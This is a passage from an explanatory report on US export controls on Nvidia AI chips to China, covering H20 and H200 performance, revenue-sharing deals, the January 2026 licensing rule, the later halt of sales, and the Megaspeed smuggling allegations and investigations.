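Neither measure includes memory, which is why the H20 was still valuable. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights from memory. The arithmetic for one user is light, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. Suppose the weights take up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads 4 terabytes per second, so it needs 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights once and can produce about 57 tokens a second. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second and can produce about 48. The H20 is therefore about 19 percent faster in this example, which is close to what SemiAnalysis reported before the launch, that one of Nvidia's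 new chips for China would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100.

This advantage shrinks when a chip serves many users at once, because each time it reads the weights, it can use them for all of those users, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. The H20 was far worse than the H100 for training, which requires heavy arithmetic throughout. But it had the full 900-gigabyte-per-second links, more than twice as fast as the H800's, because BIS's rules no longer used link speed as a test.

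| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15,800 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

### The H20 ban and the 15 percent deal

Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Beijing was discouraging companies from buying the H20, while Washington still allowed the sales. The companies bought it anyway, and analysts put 2024 shipments to China at $12 billion, according to *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban* (Lim, 2025).

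In January 2025 Bloomberg reported that Trump officials were considering restrictions on the H20, and in February that they wanted tougher controls generally. The H20 restriction that Bloomberg had said was under consideration came in April. The government told the companies privately and the public learned of it from them, as also happened with the design-software controls a month later. Nvidia said in a securities filing that it now needed a license to sell the H20 in China, and that it expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments. AMD, its main American rival, expected a charge of up to $800 million for its comparable MI308. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* quoted the government's stated reason, which was the risk that a Chinese supercomputer might use the H20.

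The H20 was still below every limit in the 2023 rule, so meeting the published limits no longer guaranteed that Nvidia could sell a chip.

Three months later the administration reversed itself and assured Nvidia it would grant licenses. According to Becher's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said China was getting only Nvidia's "fourth best chip", and reportedly traded the decision for Chinese shipments of rare-earth minerals. In August the Financial Times was the first to report that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales in return. At the 2024 sales volume, the government would have received about $1.8 billion a year from the H20 alone.

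The arrangement's legal basis was doubtful. The Constitution prohibits federal taxes on exports, and a separate statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licenses. The Congressional Research Service said both provisions could be problems, depending on how the arrangement worked. Former officials objected on policy grounds, since Washington had previously refused when Beijing tried to bargain over security controls. Taking 15 percent of the revenue in August also did nothing to reduce any security risk the H20 had posed in a Chinese supercomputer in April.

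The Chinese government then made the deal nearly worthless. Officials suggested that the H20 might contain a back door for American intelligence, which Nvidia denied. On August 21, Reuters reported that Nvidia had told suppliers to stop making the chip. In September, China's internet regulator told companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer product for China that uses ordinary graphics memory instead of the high-bandwidth memory that BIS controls.

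The same month, China's market regulator found that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 antitrust decision. Those terms required Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its GPUs, so China could punish Nvidia for withholding chips to comply with US export controls.

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Bloomberg reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped to sell China a better chip than the H20, from the newer Blackwell generation. By August 2025 Nvidia was reportedly developing a Blackwell chip for China with half the power of its B300. Members of Congress resisted, and in January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would ban Blackwell sales to China for two years.

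On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in return for a 25 percent cut of the sales for the US government. Although the H200 is an older Hopper chip, allowing its sale was a much larger concession than allowing the H20's. Nvidia lists the same peak speed for the H200 and the H100, which makes the H200's total processing performance (TPP) 6.7 times the H20's. Its memory is also faster than that of the H100 or the H20.

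The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the decision into effect on January 15, 2026, with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Roy (2026) covered the rule for Bloomberg in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* when BIS posted it two days earlier. The chips still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6.5 terabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter below both limits. BIS probably set them that high to include AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example. The H20 had been attractive because earlier rules didn't limit memory bandwidth. The new rule does, but its limit is well above the H20's bandwidth.

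To qualify, an exporter has to certify several things.

- The sale will not delay any American customer's order, or take factory capacity from chips of similar or better quality for American users.
- China's total purchases of the product will not exceed half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample of each shipment in the United States.
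- The buyer is not a military user and will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they have to pass through the United States on their way to China, and the government charges a 25 percent tariff, introduced alongside the policy, when they enter. This seems to be a way around the constitutional problem with the 15 percent deal, because Congress may tax imports. For a chip that enters the country only for testing, the tariff has much the same economic effect as an export tax.

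Some of the conditions look hard to enforce. If a buyer rents out its chips, the exporter has to verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on them to users not named in the license. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese cloud customer from releasing an open-weight model, as many leading Chinese developers do. To enforce this, BIS would have to find out which chips the developer had used.

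After the rule, BIS still presumes denial when a Chinese company seeks a license to use the same chips in a data center outside China. Alibaba could therefore get a license for H200s in Hangzhou more easily than in Kuala Lumpur, where American officials would probably find it easier to inspect them.

### Approvals, sales and the halt

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on how BIS had used the new policy. By May 11, BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, across 21 applications for a total of more than 3.4 million. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) lists some of the buyers: 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having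 ties to the Chinese military. The January rule excludes military users, so BIS evidently did not think those ties made the companies military users. BIS said the figures showed its "long track record of transparency with Congress".

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips the companies had requested, possibly in part because of the 50 percent condition. Under that condition, the companies could export 879,868 chips only if American customers had received about 1.76 million of the same products, and 3.4 million only if American customers had received 6.8 million.

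Few sales had followed the approvals. Becher wrote in mid-May that Nvidia had delivered none of the H200s. In January, China had cleared ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to import more than 400,000, and Nvidia had restarted production in March, but China later withheld permission for large-scale imports. In November, Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong and that several large internet companies had each received around 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

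On November 17 Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products in China in the quarter that ended on October 25 and included none in its forecast. At $30,000 a chip, the top price Becher gives for the H200, that is about 80,000 chips, or 9 percent of the number BIS had approved by May. The estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth $18 billion at the same price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, it had counted them in an earlier quarter, or the estimate is too high.

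Kress gave no reason for the halt. Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain it, but Nvidia was also under political pressure at home. It announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace". Washington had not withdrawn the licenses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20 that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", now that BIS had limited China's remote access to chips abroad.

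### Whether to sell

Huang argued for years that American companies should compete in China, and said in April 2026 that conceding the market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Part of the argument is that Chinese engineers who keep using CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, aren't finding and fixing the faults in Huawei's alternative. Developers would have to rework much of their CUDA code to run it on Huawei's chips. Jay Dawani, who runs the AI software company Lemurian Labs, told Becher that about 75 percent of the chips training models in Chinese data centers still ran on CUDA. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that sales of older chips would deprive Huawei of "this giant market share".

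Lutnick's rule for choosing which chips to sell was to stay one step ahead of what China can build, "so they keep buying our chips". The rule has no fixed upper limit, since it permits better chips whenever Huawei's chips improve. Lutnick was defending the H20 at the time, and five months later the administration approved a chip with almost seven times its processing power.

Critics answer that China is short of computing power and that every chip helps. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, warned that sales could strengthen the Chinese military and help the state suppress its citizens. Dawani estimated in 2025 that Nvidia had shipped more than a million H20s to China since late 2024. A million H20s equal only about 150,000 H100s by TPP, but about 1.2 million by memory speed, which matters more for running models. The critics' case against the H20 was therefore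 strong except for training, where it was fairly weak.

The choice of measure hardly matters for the H200. The 879,868 approved chips would equal roughly the same number of H100s by TPP, and more by memory speed. That is close to the million H100s' worth of foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies were expected to rent in 2026. While they could rent that much, refusing to sell them H200s would partly have moved their computing abroad. The argument for refusing became stronger in November, when BIS restricted the renting too.

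Beijing's behavior is evidence for both sides. It kept Nvidia's chips out while Chinese companies were asking for millions of them, which suggests that Chinese officials agree with Huang that relying on Nvidia would hold Huawei back. But it also fits Liza Tobin's view that sales help China through a shortage until it can rely on its own chips, since Nvidia can't make China reliant just by offering to sell. Sacks had acknowledged something similar by January 2026, saying that China was "rejecting" the H200. The critics are probably right on this point, because every chip that enters China adds computing power, while China's reliance on Nvidia depends on how many chips Beijing admits.

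Although shipments have halted, Beijing could let the H200s in Hong Kong into mainland China without any new decision in Washington if Chinese companies already own them. In total processing performance (TPP), 600,000 H200s equal four million H20s.

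## Megaspeed and the smuggling allegations

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips that the United States never licensed for them. They have had three ways to do so, and the press often calls all three smuggling. Until November 2026, US law generally prohibited only two of them.

### Diversion, hidden ownership and renting

The simplest method is physical diversion, which means shipping a controlled chip to China without a license. This has been illegal for the A100 and H100 since October 2022, and for the A800 and H800 since late 2023.

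A Chinese company can also buy chips through a foreign firm it secretly controls. Since November 2023, an unlicensed sale to a company run from China has been illegal even if the chips never leave Malaysia.

Renting was generally legal until the remote-access rule, as long as the owner of the chips really was foreign. The tenant's engineers could work on site. Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia that March with hard drives full of data, to build models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law.

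The same Malaysian data center could therefore be legal or illegal depending on who controlled the company that owned the chips.

### Planned data centers in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg published an analysis of plans to install about 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in 39 data centers in western China. Its reporters used investment approvals, tender documents and company filings.

Such documents are good evidence of demand, since companies were openly planning to use chips that nobody could legally sell them. They are much weaker evidence of supply, because Bloomberg could not establish where the developers would get so many chips. A developer might also name Nvidia's best products in an application to make the project look serious, then install whatever it could find. The 115,000 figure is best read as the number of chips these companies wanted, of which they had an unknown fraction.

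### Servers shipped through Singapore

In *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*, Gao and Hawkins (2025) reported for Bloomberg on March 3, 2025, that Singapore was investigating whether Dell and Supermicro servers shipped to Malaysia contained Nvidia chips barred from China. Singapore had charged three men with fraud four days earlier.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, so its prosecutors could not charge anyone with breaking American ones. They instead alleged fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers, an offence that carries up to 20 years in prison. By July 2026 they had charged four people and four companies, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

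In February 2025 the police and customs also began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, over possible false declarations. They wanted to know whether servers shipped through Singapore to Malaysia had then gone elsewhere. The relevant records were in other countries, and the ministry says Supermicro gave the police limited cooperation. Singapore has asked the US Justice Department and the FBI for help several times since September 2025, and says it has received little.

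### Who controls Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power for AI and became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia within three years of taking its present name. Nanos, Nishball and Patel name the Chinese technology company Alibaba as Megaspeed's primary customer in *MegaSpeed*, a review for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They could not get access to any of Megaspeed's services to test them.

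The company began in 2015 as the overseas arm of 7Road, a Chinese video game developer whose owners include the Chinese central government. In March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, 7Road's Singapore business became Megaspeed and all its shares passed to Huang Le Limited, a British Virgin Islands company. Associated Press' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) traces this history through corporate records. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed and is not related to Nvidia's Jensen Huang. By November 2023 the shares belonged to an entity owned by Singaporean businessman Tan Yong Pong. Four days after that sale, Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner, according to Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which summarizes Bloomberg's investigation.

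The license requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies took effect that same month. Every large purchase Megaspeed made therefore fell under the new rule, though the timing doesn't show why Alice Huang sold.

Nvidia's compliance staff concluded that Megaspeed's owner was based outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. That matches the paperwork, but the license requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, and the evidence on that point is less favorable to Nvidia. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (The New York Times, 2025) found two people working in the Singapore office, one of whom said that most of the directors lived in China and seldom visited. Tan was based in Shanghai. The Ministry of Home Affairs describes Alice Huang as chief executive, chairperson and a key controller of Megaspeed, although company records had stopped listing her as a director in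 2023. It also says she knowingly gave the police inaccurate information to play down her role.

This suggests that Nvidia could not tell from Megaspeed's share register who was in charge, but does not prove that a Chinese company owned Megaspeed.

Megaspeed's finances are also hard to explain. It had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023 and later imported chips worth about 800 times that amount. Its total assets rose roughly 90-fold in 2024, to almost $3 billion. Customers may have paid in advance, and Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) describes billion-dollar prepayments linked to computing rentals. Prepayment is a common way to finance a data center, but if a Chinese customer provides most of the money for the chips and then uses them, the arrangement starts to look like a purchase through an intermediary.

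### Imports and inspections

The New York Times reported the US inquiry in October 2025, citing more than half a dozen current and former officials and other people familiar with the companies. In September 2024, a BIS official had visited Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia, where Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. Unopened boxes arouse suspicion because some companies show officials their chips to pass inspections and later ship them elsewhere. Officials suspected that some chips had gone on to China but had no conclusive evidence.

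The newspaper also used trade records to identify the supplier. Between June 2024 and June 2025, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments worth nearly $2 billion. Most came from Aivres, a California company owned by Inspur, a Chinese server maker that has been on the Entity List since 2023. Legal experts told the newspaper that Aivres could buy Nvidia chips freely because it was American. One early shipment contained $25.4 million of servers with H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China but could no longer sell there.

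In December 2025, Bloomberg's investigation found more than twice as much. Cryptopolitan's summary, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, gives a total of at least $4.6 billion and 136,000 GPUs up to November 2025. Bloomberg took these figures from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records compiled by the data company Big Trade Data. More than half of the chips were Blackwells, which Trump had refused to allow into China. But when Nvidia's staff visited Megaspeed's data centers, they saw only a few thousand Blackwells, according to inventory details shared with US officials.

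Half of 136,000 is 68,000, so if the customs data are right, some 60,000 Blackwells were not in the data centers when Nvidia looked. The gap does not show where the chips were. Megaspeed might have been storing them until a building had enough power, keeping them at a site Nvidia did not visit, or selling them to another company in the region. Someone might also have taken them to China. The gap might be smaller than it appears, because trade databases are imperfect and could count a server twice if it entered Malaysia and then Indonesia.

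Storage is the most natural innocent explanation, and Nvidia said it had inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware there had not gone to China. It declined to say whether the number of chips in the warehouses matched the number missing from the data centers. At the average import price of about $34,000 per chip, storing 60,000 idle chips would tie up about $2 billion, and most of the Blackwells had arrived more than six months earlier. In mid-December Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the products. A list of serial numbers matched to locations would show where the chips were on the day of the inspection, but not whether they were moved afterward.

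Bloomberg found other clues that pointed to China. In a 2024 presentation for investors, written in Mandarin, Megaspeed boasted of a very large cluster in an unnamed "specific area". A Chinese company with the same branding was advertising jobs working on restricted Nvidia GPUs near a site in Shanghai. These clues are suggestive, but a job advertisement doesn't show who owned the chips or how they got there.

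Megaspeed made most of the purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, the compliance date for the AI diffusion rule. That deadline gave any buyer in Malaysia a reason to hurry, so the timing seems less suspicious than it would otherwise. It matters more for whether the purchases were legal. If Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, most of them were illegal on any reading of the rules, because they came before the period of confusion over Chinese subsidiaries.

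Megaspeed said it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diversion. Malaysia's investment and trade ministry had so far seen no clear evidence of violations and invited anyone with credible information to provide it. Bloomberg reported no clear evidence of illegal transfers to China.

Nvidia had nevertheless stopped selling to Megaspeed months earlier. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement in November 2026 that Nvidia had put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after investigators asked for its sales records. In October 2025, Nvidia had told The New York Times that Megaspeed had not submitted new orders for months, without explaining why. The ban doesn't contradict Nvidia's claim to have found no diversion, since it may have been a precaution, but readers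 would have judged that claim differently if they had known about the ban.

The ban may not have stopped every delivery either, since Bloomberg's customs data included another batch of Blackwells in November 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors, server makers and other partners. Deliveries can therefore continue after Nvidia stops taking orders.

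In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that BDC, a data center operator owned by Bain Capital, had replaced Megaspeed as a tenant. BDC had been Megaspeed's largest site by far, and Nvidia had seen vast quantities of servers there the previous fall. The story, which Free Malaysia Today ran as *Bain Capital’s data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), raised the question of where those servers would go. The chips Nvidia had counted might already have been moved. Nvidia had promised in December to visit again "in the near future", but would not tell Bloomberg whether it had been back to BDC or knew of the change.

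### The investigation and the dispute in Washington

Singapore finished part of its inquiry in February 2026. The police and prosecutors found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering the country. This finding covers only Huang and only Singapore's laws. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

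Accounts differ on when Singapore learned of US interest in Megaspeed. The New York Times' sources said US officials raised their concerns with Singapore after the September 2024 visit, but Singapore says it first learned of the interest on June 24, 2025, when BIS agents came to check the company and interview Alice Huang.

What happened next is also disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report from early November 2026 that the Commerce Department's inquiry had stalled. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) also summarizes the report. According to the Times, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who oversees BIS. The case later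 moved to the Justice Department at its request. The Commerce Department said it had acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement attributes the change to the June inspection, after which the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. Both versions could be true, since the statement doesn't address the lawyer's call. Prosecutors had announced no charges against Megaspeed by early December.

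On November 12, Nvidia announced that Jensen Huang was stepping down as chief executive. The New York Times had reported that US officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy, recruited to influence Nvidia to make its advanced chips more available to China, and there were reports of a personal relationship between her and Jensen Huang. The espionage claim remains an allegation. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, Beijing called the claim unsubstantiated, and Singapore had not investigated Alice Huang for espionage. The export-control case doesn't depend on the claim, because Nvidia's staff could have ignored warning signs about an important customer whether or not she worked for a government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his concern was whether Nvidia had "a culture of compliance".

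Huang was away for eleven days. On November 23 the board voted unanimously to bring him back, saying that input from the US government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). He returned as chief executive, president and a member of the board (Hunt, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back at NVIDIA*). Reuters' *Jensen Huang's Comeback to Nvidia Underscores His Outsized Grip on AI* (2026) also covered the reinstatement.

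Meanwhile, Bessent had turned against Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Axios reported that Lutnick had spent months undoing efforts to hold Megaspeed accountable, and that Bessent had confronted him about it in the White House Situation Room. Bessent would not discuss that meeting, but he told CNBC on November 13 that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months". "Commerce has the pen," he said. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) collects these reports and one from The New York Times about a $7 billion deal under which Oracle would lease chips to the Chinese company Tencent. When officials approached Oracle about canceling the deal, Kessler said that Lutnick had objections, because canceling it would halt a shipment of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips.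 Lutnick had also argued that tighter controls would inflame the trade war with China. Lutnick and Jensen Huang were due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on December 10.

BIS filed the Entity List rule on November 23, the day Huang returned. Semafor reported the filing first, according to *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026). The rule covers Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and sets a presumption of denial for licenses. One of the six is Apex Enterprise Solutions, which Reuters identified as a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would pursue all legal avenues.

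Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule alleges a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any occurred. BIS can list a company on that basis, whereas prosecutors have to prove a crime. The listing cannot recover chips Megaspeed imported earlier, and it may have only a modest effect on chip sales because Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. It will affect the supply of parts and software more, because it covers everything under US export rules.

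### Estimates of total smuggling

The chips that investigators have traced into China are worth far less than the sums in the Megaspeed reports. In September 2026, C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyzes trade and corporate records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, enough to buy about eight chips at Megaspeed's average import price. Megaspeed's single delivery of H800s in June 2024 was worth almost twice as much as all 50 shipments combined.

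C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It argues that its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents. That is surely right, since smugglers rarely label their goods accurately, but the size of the undercount is unknown. C4ADS found no separate evidence of the size of Megaspeed's imports and cites the $4.6 billion figure from press reports.

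Larger figures come from less transparent sources. The New York Times wrote in 2025 that smugglers had moved "perhaps hundreds of thousands" of chips into China, attributing the estimate to unnamed experts. According to the joint statement, seventeen defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office have been accused of smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors in all. The highest figure for Megaspeed comes from The Information, which, according to Rogelberg, reported that Megaspeed and Speedmatrix had shipped at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China over two years. This is $2.9 billion more than the imports Bloomberg found, so either the customs records omit a great deal, or the figure includes chips that Chinese companies used outside China.

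That distinction also affects how much smuggling matters compared with the legal routes. If smugglers had brought in 200,000 H100s, Chinese companies would have gained computing power equal to about a fifth of what they were expected to rent abroad in 2026.
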